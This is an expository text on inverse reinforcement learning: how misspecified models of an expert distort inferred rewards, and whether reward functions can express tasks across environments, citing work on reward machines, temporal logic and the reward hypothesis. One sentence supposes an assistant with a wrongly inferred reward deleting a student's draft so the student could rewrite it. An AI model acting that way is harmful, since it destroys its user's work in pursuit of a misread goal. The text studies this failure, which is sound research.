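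A range is a good answer for someone who only has to make a forecast, but a learner that has to act can use it directly only if the same action is best under every remaining reward function.

### Ranking export subsidies

Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues also applied their method to a 2007 study by Sanghamitra Das, Mark Roberts and James Tybout. Governments in developing countries often subsidise exporters, and Das, Roberts and Tybout asked which kind of subsidy brings in the most export revenue per peso spent. The new analysis uses data on 64 Colombian makers of knitted fabric from 1981 to 1991. The three subsidies compared were payments of 2 per cent of export revenue, 28 per cent of the yearly fixed cost of exporting, and 25 per cent of the cost of starting to export.

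Das, Roberts and Tybout had assumed that firms get nothing when they stop exporting, and that entry and fixed costs don't vary with conditions such as the exchange rate. They found that the revenue subsidy gave the best return, followed by the fixed-cost subsidy and then the entry subsidy. The table shows the estimated return under the milder assumptions, in pesos of export revenue per peso of subsidy.

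| Assumptions | Revenue subsidy | Fixed-cost subsidy | Entry subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs not negative | 15.1 | 11.6 to 17.1 | 6.1 to 13.2 |
| Limits on profits and entry costs added | 15.1 | 11.7 to 13.3 | 7.9 to 12.9 |
| Constant scrap value added | 15.1 | 11.9 to 12.6 | 8.9 to 9.4 |

The revenue subsidy has a single number in every row because it makes a known change to a part of the payoff that the data determine. Under the weakest assumptions, the fixed-cost subsidy might still be better than the revenue subsidy. Adding the limits on profits and entry costs puts the revenue subsidy first, but the ranges for the other two subsidies overlap. The full original order returns only if the scrap value is the same in all conditions.

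Scrap values affect the ranking because they influence which firms enter and leave. If firms get more for leaving when their export revenue is low, an entry subsidy encourages weak exporters to enter and leave repeatedly while strong ones stay. The firms that remain then bring in a lot of revenue per peso of subsidy. A constant scrap value rules this out, so weak exporters stay longer and the best possible return on the entry subsidy falls from 12.9 to 9.4.

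These ranges treat the choice probabilities, which were estimated from only 64 firms, as exact. With the constant scrap value, the 90 per cent confidence intervals are 13.5 to 18.0 for the revenue subsidy, 11.0 to 13.7 for the fixed-cost subsidy and 5.0 to 13.6 for the entry subsidy. All three intervals overlap, so the ranking remains uncertain even under the strongest of the three sets of assumptions.

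## Experts who do not optimise as assumed

Rust could estimate Zurcher's costs only by assuming that Zurcher made the best possible decisions about engines. Every IRL method needs an assumption of this kind, and the argument's fifth premise is that the assumption is true.

The learner starts with a model f of the expert, which gives the policy that each reward would produce. It observes a policy π and looks for a reward R with f(R) = π. Suppose the expert really turns rewards into behaviour by a different rule, g. Then the observed policy is g(R*), where R* is the true reward, and the learner ends up with a reward that satisfies

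f(R) = g(R*)

Where f and g differ, R usually has to differ from R* to make up for it, so the expert's mistakes become part of the reward. A clone also repeats the expert's mistakes, but an inferred reward can turn them into different mistakes when the environment changes.

### An impatient expert

Suppose an agent starts at a fork. In the source environment, the left path reaches the goal in two steps but fails 30 per cent of the time, and the right path always reaches it in four. The goal is worth 1, and nothing else has a reward. The task's discount factor is 0.9, which makes the right path better. But the expert uses a discount factor of 0.7, so it values the left path 0.103 more than the right. The expert is soft-optimal with a temperature of 0.05, so it takes the left path 89 per cent of the time.

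The learner knows the temperature and the value of the goal, but wrongly assumes that the expert's discount factor is 0.9. It allows for an unknown penalty c on every step. To explain the expert's choices, it solves

(0.567 − 1.9c) − (0.656 − 3.439c) = 0.103

and finds that c is about 0.125. The learner has mistaken the expert's impatience for a dislike of walking.

In the target environment, the left path reliably reaches the goal in eight steps, and the right path ends after one step at a locked gate.

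| | Left path | Right path | Better path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source, true reward | 0.567 | 0.656 | Right |
| Source, as the expert sees it | 0.343 | 0.240 | Left |
| Source, inferred reward | 0.330 | 0.227 | Left |
| Target, true reward | 0.430 | 0 | Left |
| Target, as the expert would see it | 0.058 | 0 | Left |
| Target, inferred reward | −0.280 | −0.125 | Right |

The inferred reward fits the expert's behaviour perfectly in the source, but a learner that plans with it in the target rejects eight steps as too many, walks to the gate and earns nothing. A clone still goes left 89 per cent of the time in the target and earns 0.38 on average. Even the expert, despite its impatience, would prefer the left path there.

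A learner that knew about the impatience would infer a penalty of 0. It could then replan with the task's own discount factor and take the right path in the source, which is better than what the expert usually does. So a correct model of the expert's mistakes lets a learner avoid them.

### Telling goals from planning

The learner could try to estimate how the expert plans along with the expert's reward, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't determine both.

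"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" describes an expert as a reward function paired with a planner, which can be any rule that turns a reward into a policy. A pair is compatible with the expert's behaviour if applying the planner to the reward gives the observed policy. Every reward belongs to some compatible pair, because a planner can ignore the reward and always return the observed policy.

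Watching the expert in more environments doesn't solve this problem, although it can remove the ambiguity that remains even when we model the expert perfectly. In the building with two doors, swapping the doors shows whether a soft-optimal expert wants the treasure or just likes door A. But it can't rule out an expert who wants to reach the empty room and always makes the worst possible choice.

That explanation seems absurd, and one might expect a preference for simple explanations to exclude it. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a pair by the length of its shortest program. They then considered three "degenerate" pairs:

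- a planner that ignores the reward and returns the observed policy, with a reward of zero everywhere
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with the action-matching reward, which pays 1 for doing what the expert does
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of the action-matching reward

The proof that these pairs are about as simple as any other has three steps:

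1. Take any compatible pair, such as the true one. Running its planner on its reward gives the policy, so the shortest program for the policy is at most slightly longer than the program for the pair.
2. A program for the policy needs only a few more lines to produce each degenerate pair.
3. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest compatible pair.

A similar argument applies to an expert who always chooses badly. If the reward in the true pair is negated and the planner minimises instead of maximises, the behaviour stays the same and the program grows by a few characters. A learner therefore can't use simplicity to determine whether the expert is pursuing something or trying to avoid it and failing.

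"Slightly longer" depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true pair has a one-character name and every other pair needs a very long program. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the result to "reasonable" languages, in which the steps of the proof take little code, but acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. They also sketch a proof that counting running time as well as length doesn't help.

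Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that the true pair is more complicated than the degenerate ones. They reason that people disagree about which choices are rational, and that a full description of human planning would need many numbers, such as separate ones for how strongly an irrelevant figure affects what people will pay for chocolate and for wine. If the conjecture is right, a learner that looks for the simplest pair will prefer a degenerate one. Even if it is wrong, the pairs may be nearly equal in complexity, which would make simplicity a poor basis for choosing a reward.

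People judge one another's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as sensible planning. They call these "normative assumptions" and argue that a learner needs some too.

### Which errors in the model matter

Most IRL methods assume a particular kind of planner. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate worked out how wrong the assumption can be before the inferred reward suffers. They considered a perfect optimiser, a soft-optimal expert and a Boltzmann-rational expert. Like the soft-optimal expert, the Boltzmann-rational expert chooses better actions more often, but it values each action as if it will make no mistakes afterwards.

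They judged the inferred reward by two standards. The weaker requires it to have the same optimal policies as the true reward in the source environment, and the stronger requires it to rank all policies there in the same order as the true reward does. The table assumes unlimited data.

| The learner's model | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
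|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimiser | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the expert sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | Wrong temperature |
| Soft-optimal | Wrong temperature, and others with no simple description | Wrong temperature |

The Boltzmann-rational model is the most forgiving because the weaker standard only requires the learner to identify the best action in each state. The impatient expert doesn't qualify even for this model, because it usually takes the worse path.

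None of the three models tolerates an error in the discount factor or the dynamics, except in trivial cases such as an environment where actions make no difference. In 2022, Skalse and Abate presumed that a small error of this kind would at least leave the inferred reward's ranking similar to the true one. They later proved that it need not, in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024). However small the error, the distance between the inferred and true rewards can reach 0.5 on the earlier scale from 0 to 1, which is typical of unrelated rewards.

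A learner that assumes the wrong discount factor can infer the wrong reward. Suppose an agent can pay 89.5 now to receive 100 one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the investment is worth 0.9 × 100 − 89.5 = 0.5. An expert with a discount factor of 0.89 values it at −0.5 and declines. A learner that assumes 0.9 can explain this choice by inferring that the payment costs the expert 90.5. That is only about 1 per cent too high, but it makes declining look better than investing. Larger sums would have the same effect if the two discount factors were closer.

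A slightly wrong belief about probabilities can do the same. A lottery ticket that costs 99.5 and has a 1 per cent chance of winning 10,000 makes an average profit of 0.5. An expert who thinks the chance is 0.99 per cent expects a loss of 0.5.

Skalse and Abate also proved that tiny changes in the observed policy can reverse the inferred reward. In the two-door building, a soft-optimal expert with a temperature of 1 takes door A 50.2 per cent of the time if the treasure room is worth 0.01 more than the empty room, and 49.8 per cent if it is worth 0.01 less. A few careless choices could make one expert look like the other. Ruling out small rewards doesn't solve this, because potential shaping can add large numbers to a reward without strengthening the expert's preference.

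These are worst-case results, so a single pair of rewards can be enough for a model to fail. The distance is also relative to what is at stake. The learner who declines the investment loses only 0.5, but that is the most its choice could affect.

Restricting the possible rewards can help. The learner at the fork had to estimate only the penalty per step. If the expert's discount factor had been 0.89, the learner would have inferred a penalty of about 0.01 and still taken the correct path in the target. Skalse and Abate warn that such a restriction must not exclude the true reward. It also doesn't protect against large errors, since the learner at the fork could still have inferred a penalty of 0.

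### Building in known biases

One response is to give the learner a more realistic model of people. Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but on day 30 some of them take the $100 instead of waiting. No constant discount factor can explain this reversal. Hyperbolic discounting can, because it reduces the value of a reward steeply over a short delay and more gradually after that. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman built this and other biases into methods for inferring preferences. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses how far behaviour determines the reward of an agent that discounts non-exponentially.

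This approach assumes that the researcher has chosen the right bias. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month early and still misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A learner that models only hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. An assistant with that reward might delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

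### Learning the expert's biases

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the expert's biases from data instead. They assumed that an expert plans in the same way across similar tasks. This alone cannot distinguish an expert who maximises a reward from one who minimises its negative, so they needed a further assumption. They tested two, that the learner knows the true reward for some of the tasks and that the expert is close to optimal.

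The researchers simulated six experts on 14-by-14 grids. One was optimal, two discounted hyperbolically, one was short-sighted, one overestimated how reliably its moves would work, and one underestimated this. Each also had a noisy version that sometimes chose worse actions. A neural network learned to imitate the expert's planning, and the researchers then looked for the rewards that would make the network behave like the expert. For comparison, they also trained the network on a fixed model of the expert and, separately, replaced the network with an exact planner.

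The table shows the percentage of the maximum true reward that an optimal planner earned with the inferred rewards, averaged over the six experts.

| Model of the expert | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes an optimal expert | 87 | 47 |
| Network, assumes a Boltzmann-rational expert | 75 | 85 |
| Network, learns from tasks with known rewards | 87 | 92 |
| Network, starts as optimal and then adapts | 87 | 86 |
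| Exact planner, fixed model | 96 | 48 |

Learning the expert's biases worked better on the whole than assuming a fixed model of the expert with the same kind of network. Shah and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the network's inaccuracy reduced performance more than learning the biases improved it, because the exact planner scored 98 per cent with the optimal expert, while the networks that learned the biases scored 86 to 87. That conclusion is fair for experts without noise, but with noisy experts the exact planner did much worse than the networks that learned. In these grids, wrong assumptions about noise did more harm than ignoring the biases.

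The assumption that the expert is close to optimal was essential when no rewards were known. The network that adapted had first learned to plan optimally. Without that initial training, the inferred rewards earned only 3 per cent of the maximum. Yet the version without it was best at predicting what the optimal expert would do after the walls moved, with 72 per cent accuracy, compared with 64 per cent for the version that started as optimal. As Armstrong and Mindermann's argument suggests, a learner can predict an expert well and still infer a useless reward.

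All of these experts were simulated. Shah and colleagues consider it a strong assumption that a real person has the same biases in every task, since people may use different rules of thumb for different kinds of work.

### Evidence other than behaviour

A learner could also ask the expert. At the fork, asking once whether eight steps to the goal are worth the effort would have revealed that the expert doesn't mind walking. Skalse and Abate suggest combining IRL with other sources of data, and cite Ibarz and colleagues (2018), who used both preferences and demonstrations to learn rewards for Atari games. Relying on people's answers assumes that the answers reflect what they want, or at least that the learner knows how the answers go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that question order can change what people say about their own values.

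One could also look at how the expert makes decisions. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand. Only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob win, but he is playing confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out that Bob probably can't beat her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he has the winning cards. Either calculation leads to the same call. If Alice were a program, someone could find out which one she used by reading the code, provided the variables mean what their names suggest. For a person, one would first have to work out what the signals in the brain stand for.

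### When the damage stays in proportion

Villin and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, a slightly wrong model of the expert causes only limited error. They assume that the expert is soft-optimal for the same reward in every available environment, though that reward may differ slightly from the true one. Let ε be the expert's largest shortfall in any of those environments, judged by the true reward. The learner's shortfall is then at most a constant times the sum of ε and the usual error from limited data. More demonstrations reduce the error from limited data but not ε. If the target is not one of the available environments, the earlier bias from unobserved aspects of the reward also remains.

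A wrong temperature satisfies this assumption, because it has the same effect as multiplying the reward by a constant. The bound on ε then grows with the square of the relative error in the temperature, so halving a small error cuts the bound to a quarter.

"Slightly" is a strict condition here. The distance between the expert's feature weights and the true ones can be at most

1 / (ηBH(H + 1))

counting only differences that behaviour in the available environments can reveal. H is the number of steps in a run, B is a limit on the size of the features, and η is one divided by the temperature. Villin and colleagues' experiments used 100 steps, a limit of 1 and an η of 20. With those values, the distance can be at most about 0.000005, when the full list of weights can have a length of up to 1. The guarantee therefore covers only very small errors in runs of that length, although the method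 may tolerate larger ones in practice.

The impatient expert doesn't satisfy the assumption. Its choices imply a penalty of 0.125 per step in the source but would imply 0.079 in the target, so no single penalty fits its choices in both. The learner loses 0.43 in the target, which is out of proportion to the expert's average shortfall of only about 0.08 in the source. If the learner could watch the expert in both places, it could at least tell from the differing penalties that something was wrong with its model.

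## Whether a reward can state the same task in every environment

Most of the failures so far occurred because the learner inferred the wrong reward. The sixth premise of the argument for IRL is the more basic claim that a reward function can express the task at all. If it can't, even a person who knows exactly what they want cannot write a reward that carries over to new dynamics.

### A penalty that stops working

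In *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (2017), Littman, Topcu and colleagues argue that rewards are an excellent way to control an agent but a poor way to describe behaviour independently of the environment. They compare a reward function to a computer program that takes an environment as input and outputs a policy. The same program ought to work on every input.

In their example, the task is to maximise the probability of reaching a goal without touching a bad state, such as bumping into a table. The agent has two actions. The first leads through a bad state for one step and then to the goal. The second leads through a clean state to the goal, but with probability p the agent instead slips into a different bad state and stays there forever. The first action always fails, and the second succeeds with probability 1 − p, so the second is better whenever p is below 1.

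The obvious reward is 1 at the goal and −r for every step in a bad state. With a discount factor of 0.8, the two actions are worth

touching a bad state once: 0.64 − 0.8r

risking getting stuck: 0.64(1 − p) − 4pr

where the 4 is the discounted number of steps that a stuck agent spends in the bad state. The second action comes out ahead when

r × (0.8 − 4p) > 0.64p

| Chance of slipping, p | Penalties that produce the right choice |
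|---|---|
| 0.1 | Above 0.16 |
| 0.15 | Above 0.48 |
| 0.19 | Above 3.04 |
| 0.2 or more | None |

The penalty for getting stuck is five times the penalty for one touch. If the agent slips at least one time in five, the second action's expected penalty is at least as large as the first's, and raising r doesn't help.

When p is 0.3, the agent makes the right choice only if bad states carry a positive reward of more than 0.48, which Littman and colleagues say is bound to cause other problems. An IRL learner could easily infer such a reward. Suppose it watches an expert take the second action when p is 0.3, knows that the goal is worth 1, and assumes that all bad states have the same reward. Only a positive reward, such as 0.5, would fit what it saw. If someone then repairs the floor so that the agent never slips, the learner values the first action at 1.04 and the second at 0.64, so it takes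 the first and deliberately passes through the bad state.

A designer could instead score the two bad states differently, with a penalty of 0.8 for the one on the way to the goal and none for the one where the agent gets stuck. This reward leads to the right choice for every p below 1, but it encodes the layout. If the two bad states swap places, it leads to the wrong action.

In the example of the two routes to a goal, one reward worked for every failure rate only because the task was to maximise that reward. Here the task is defined separately from the reward, so the reward has to match it.

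### Adding a memory

The total penalty grows each time the agent touches a bad state, whereas the task depends only on whether it ever does. Littman and colleagues therefore express the task as "no bad state until the goal" in geometric LTL, a version of linear temporal logic (LTL). LTL is a formal language for describing sequences of events with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". In the geometric version, each operator also has a fixed chance of expiring at every step, and the agent fails if it hasn't reached the goal when "until" expires.

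To plan with the formula, they turn it into a small machine that tracks progress, combine this machine with the environment, and pay a reward of 1 for satisfying the formula. The first touch of a bad state moves the machine to "failed", and later touches make no difference. The agent then takes the second action for every p below 1. (The paper at one point names the first action, but its argument requires the second.)

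This solution still uses a reward. Littman and colleagues attribute its success to the extra memory, which lets the reward depend on whether the agent has already entered a bad state. A defender of rewards can reply that a reward function does state the task when the memory is included in the state.

Reward machines apply this idea more widely. They attach a small automaton to the environment, and the reward depends on the automaton's state as well as the agent's. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes them as keeping enough memory to turn a history-dependent reward into an ordinary one. In its mining example, reaching the marketplace earns a reward of 1 if the agent has collected gold and 1.1 if it has collected platinum.

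The reply is sound, but it means that whoever supplies the reward must also supply the memory, because the memory belongs to the task and not to the environment. In another of Littman and colleagues' examples, an agent must reach a red cell without touching a blue one and then go to a green cell. It may cross blue cells once it has been to red. Adding the memory turns the 25-state grid into a 98-state MDP. An IRL learner that records only the agent's position would see the expert walk around the blue cells at first and straight through them later, and it would have difficulty fitting both behaviors with one fixed score for blue.

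### Three definitions of a task

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* separates the question of what a task is from the question of how to convey it to an agent, and treats reward as an answer only to the second. It then considers three definitions of a task:

- a set of acceptable policies
- a ranking of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked
- a ranking of trajectories of a fixed length, such as "reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or at least the subgoal in under twenty"

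The paper proves that, under all three definitions, some tasks have no Markov reward (a reward that ignores earlier history). One such task is "always move in the same direction" on a grid. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction, but no Markov reward makes these four better than all the others.

A smaller case shows why. Suppose an agent visits two rooms in turn and presses button 1 or button 2 in each, and the buttons don't affect where it goes. The task is to press different buttons in the two rooms. Let x and y be the discounted amounts by which the reward favours button 2 in the first and second rooms. Compared with pressing button 1 twice, the two acceptable policies earn x and y more, and pressing button 2 twice earns x + y more. For both acceptable policies to beat pressing button 1 twice, x and y must be positive. But then x + y is larger than either, so pressing button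 2 twice, which fails the task, earns the most.

The paper also gives an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or establishes that none exists. For a set of acceptable policies, it works as follows:

1. List every policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action.
2. Compute how often, with discounting, each listed policy and each acceptable policy visits every state.
3. Use linear programming to look for rewards that give all the acceptable policies the same value and every listed policy a value lower by at least some margin, and make that margin as large as possible.
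4. If the margin is positive, return the reward. Otherwise, report that there is none.

A policy is optimal if no single change of action can improve it, so the algorithm doesn't need to check every policy. Its running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

The researchers ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. Under nearly every condition they tried, some sets could not be expressed by any reward. The share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Inexpressible tasks therefore also occur outside contrived examples, but few people would want a random set of policies, so the experiment gives little evidence about how often useful tasks are affected. The underlying theorem shows only that some finite environments have an inexpressible task, but *The syntax and semantics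 of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) restates it as though all of them did.

The algorithm can search for one reward that works in several environments at once, but the paper also proves that a task may have a suitable reward in each environment and none that works in all of them. The two-door building is an example when rewards depend only on the state. For the task "take door A", the treasure room must have the higher reward before the swap, and the empty room must have it afterwards. The paper concludes that a designer may need to know exactly which environment the agent will be in.

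That conclusion depends on defining tasks by policies. If the doors in a building may move, "take door A" is an odd thing to want, and most people would rather describe the outcome they want.

### When preferences reduce to a reward

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, define goals by outcomes. They start from preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. These preferences make no reference to the environment, which only limits the histories an agent can bring about. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward can represent the preferences exactly when they satisfy five axioms:

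1. Completeness: for any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
3. Independence: mixing A and B with the same third option, at the same odds, doesn't change which is better.
4. Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same experience in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor that depends only on that experience.

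The first four come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of utility. They already guarantee a number u for every history, and one could define the reward for each step as the amount it adds to u. But that amount may depend on everything that happened earlier. The fifth axiom removes this dependence, so that for an experience t followed by a history h

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

where r is the reward and the discount factor γ can differ from one experience to another.

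This theorem is the best support for the sixth premise. The preferences are defined without reference to the environment, so the same r and γ represent them under any dynamics, as long as the observations and actions keep their meaning.

Littman and colleagues' task satisfies the axioms. A reward of 1 for reaching the goal is enough to express it if the discount factor is 0 at the goal and in bad states and 1 everywhere else, so that nothing after a bad state counts. The first action is then worth 0 and the second 1 − p, which ranks them correctly for every p below 1. The agent needs no extra memory. The penalty failed because it came with a fixed discount factor of 0.8. However, this solution makes the discount factor part of the task description, whereas IRL methods usually take it as given and infer only the reward.

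The theorem also helps explain the earlier counterexamples. The two-button task breaks the fifth axiom because the value of pressing button 2 in the second room depends on which button the agent pressed in the first. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* gives another counterexample, in which one policy must be preferred to a second that differs only in a state the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues rule out this preference from the start, since both policies produce the same histories.

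### Goals that break the axioms

Some ordinary goals break the axioms. Suppose a company wants a robot to make as many deliveries as possible while keeping its chance of a crash at or below 10 per cent. A cautious plan averages 5 deliveries with a 10 per cent chance of a crash, and a fast plan averages 8 with a 12 per cent chance. The fast plan exceeds the limit, so the company has to choose the cautious one. Then an unreliable battery starts leaving the robot at the depot on half of all days. The cautious plan now averages 2.5 deliveries with a 5 per cent chance of a crash, and the fast plan averages 4 with a 6 per cent chance. Both are within the limit, so the company prefers the fast plan.

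No reward function can reproduce this switch. The battery failures halve each plan's score and add the same amount to both, so a reward that ranks the cautious plan first with the old battery also ranks it first with the new one. The company's preferences violate the independence axiom. Bowling and colleagues analyse a similar example and cite Szepesvári's 2020 result that one generally can't reduce a goal with such limits to a single reward.

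People can also have a strict order of priorities. If no number of deliveries could justify any increase in the risk to a pedestrian, the preferences violate continuity. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) identifies a condition under which preferences need a reward made of two numbers, where the second matters only when the first is tied. It shows that optimal policies for such rewards keep many convenient properties of optimal policies for ordinary rewards, unlike optimal policies under limits like the company's. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that writing a goal as a reward also requires assuming that all values can be compared with each other.

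Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study tasks with several objectives, tasks that involve attitudes to risk, and what they call modal tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. They find that a single Markov reward can't express most tasks of each kind. Modal tasks pose a particular problem for transfer. "Never enter a room you couldn't get out of" is a clear instruction in any building, and in a particular building a designer could express it by penalising the rooms without an exit. But if someone changes which doors lock behind the agent, the dynamics change, so the reward has to penalise different rooms even though the task is the same.

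These limits also affect inferred rewards. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) warns that a reward inferred with IRL may not capture an agent's preferences adequately unless those preferences satisfy the axioms. IRL algorithms normally return a reward even when they don't. In the delivery example, a large penalty for crashes would fit data from the old battery alone, and the error would show only after the battery changed.

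### Temporal logic as a rival

Ordinary LTL has no discounting or expiring operators. Its formulas mention only labels, such as "goal" and "bad", so they apply to any environment where someone has labelled the states, even one with entirely new states and actions. Rewards can have the same advantage if they too depend only on labels, as in the reward machines that Alur, Bansal and colleagues define in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*.

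A formula can also be too coarse. If the agent in Littman and colleagues' example is certain to slip, both actions violate the formula, so it ranks a single bump no higher than being stuck forever, whereas the penalty would rank the single bump higher.

LTL's best-known difficulty is with learning. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that a learner that doesn't know the dynamics can work out in advance how many trials it needs to be confident of a nearly optimal policy only for formulas that a fixed number of steps can settle. These include "reach the goal within 100 steps" but not "eventually reach the goal".

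Their explanation uses two environments. In one, pressing the first button moves the agent to the goal with probability p, and pressing the second moves it to a trap with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens. In the other environment, the buttons have swapped effects. Until the agent has moved at least once, it can only guess which environment it is in. To be right with probability 1 − δ, it may need at least

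N ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p)

presses. For 95 per cent confidence, that is 22 presses if p is 0.1, about 2,300 if p is 0.001 and about 2.3 million if p is one in a million. A learner that doesn't know p can't tell when it has pressed enough. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern with existing algorithms, which needed many more samples as p fell.

A discounted reward avoids the problem by making the mistake lose little value. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a p of 0.001, even the right button is worth less than 0.01, because the agent will probably reach the goal so late that the reward is discounted to almost nothing. Expiring operators work the same way. Littman and colleagues consider the task of staying in a good state forever. Under ordinary LTL, the probability of success drops from 1 to 0 if the agent has any chance of leaving at each step. If the operator has a 10 per cent chance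 of expiring at each step, a 0.1 per cent chance of leaving lowers the probability of success only to about 99 per cent.

But expiring operators make speed matter even when the task is only to succeed eventually. With a 10 per cent chance of expiring, "eventually reach the goal" gives the two routes the same ranking as a discount factor of 0.9, so the agent may take the short route even though the safe one never fails.

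Discounted rewards can't express "eventually" either. In the two-route example, a reward for reaching the goal favours the safe route only if 1 − p is less than γ². With a discount factor of 0.99, it favours the short route when p is below about 0.02. Alur and colleagues prove that in some environments, no reward with a fixed discount factor below 1 expresses "eventually reach the goal" for all transition probabilities, even if the reward can depend on the entire history. In their proof, the reliable option is so slow that discounting reduces its rewards to almost nothing.

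Averaging rewards over the long run, instead of discounting them, removes this obstacle. If the agent receives 1 on every step after it first reaches the goal, its long-run average equals its probability of ever getting there, whatever the dynamics. More complicated tasks need more memory. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) gives the example of a car that must visit a petrol station exactly once. Without memory, one visit adds nothing to the long-run average, so a car that never visits the station can score as well as one that visits once. The paper proves that average rewards with a finite memory can express any LTL formula, whatever the transition probabilities, answering a question Alur and colleagues had left open.

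That is a strong result in favour of rewards, but the translation needs the list of states and their labels. If the building gains a new wing, someone has to construct the reward again from the unchanged formula. Average rewards also have the same learning problem as LTL, and the paper's guarantee of an optimal policy holds only in the limit of endless learning. The difficulty therefore comes from the goal of succeeding however long it takes, not from whether that goal is written as a reward or in LTL.

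A task with a deadline is much easier to state as a reward. Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* that a reward of 1 at the deadline if the agent has satisfied the formula, and 0 otherwise, expresses the task exactly. The reward may need a memory of the run, but it doesn't depend on the dynamics. Many practical tasks have a deadline or could have one, so the sixth premise is fairly safe for them. Such a reward may still be hard to learn from, because the agent gets no feedback until the end. Jothimurugan and colleagues note that designers often add hints, such as a penalty for distance from the goal, and so mix the statement of the task with help in learning it. A hint about distance can mislead the agent after someone moves the walls, even if the task is the same.

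### Instructions in words

Language models have made plain instructions a practical alternative to both rewards and formulas. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) argues that a description in words can specify behaviour across domains, whereas engineers tailor rewards to particular environments. It suggests that a language model asked for "efficient collaboration" could write suitable rewards for robots in warehouses, kitchens or construction sites. The passage argues this without testing it, but working systems already use this approach within single environments.

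*Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes a system called Eureka. A language model is given a task description and the environment's source code, and writes a reward function as a program. It then revises the program through evolutionary search, using a written summary of how training went. On 29 simulated tasks, Eureka's rewards did better than those of human experts 83 per cent of the time. A similar system, Text2Reward, matched or beat expert rewards on most of 17 tasks.

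In these systems, a designer would carry the instruction to a new environment, together with the model's knowledge of what the words mean. The model can write a new reward from the new source code, so the old one doesn't need to transfer. The reward is still useful because the reinforcement learning algorithm needs a number to maximise. Abel and Ho's comparison of eleven ways to represent goals suggests why rewards remain useful. They list eight that can express more than Markov rewards, but Markov rewards are easy to compute with.

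The success rates don't show whether the rewards themselves would transfer, because the language model was given the code of the environment it was writing for. A direct test would change the dynamics and compare two agents, one trained on the old reward and the other on a new one written from the same instruction. If both agents did equally well, the old reward would have transferred, and reusing it would take less work than writing a new one.

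Instructions also leave decisions to whoever interprets them. The instruction "The robots should work together efficiently without collisions", which *The End of Reward Engineering* calls more expressive than any scalar function, doesn't specify how much delay is acceptable to avoid a small risk of a collision, so two language models could choose different trade-offs. A model can also turn a sound instruction into a reward that doesn't transfer to another environment. If it translates "reach the goal without touching a bad state" into a penalty of 0.5 per step, the reward works when the agent slips 15 per cent of the time but fails at 20 per cent. If it ends the run at the first bad state instead, the reward works at both rates.
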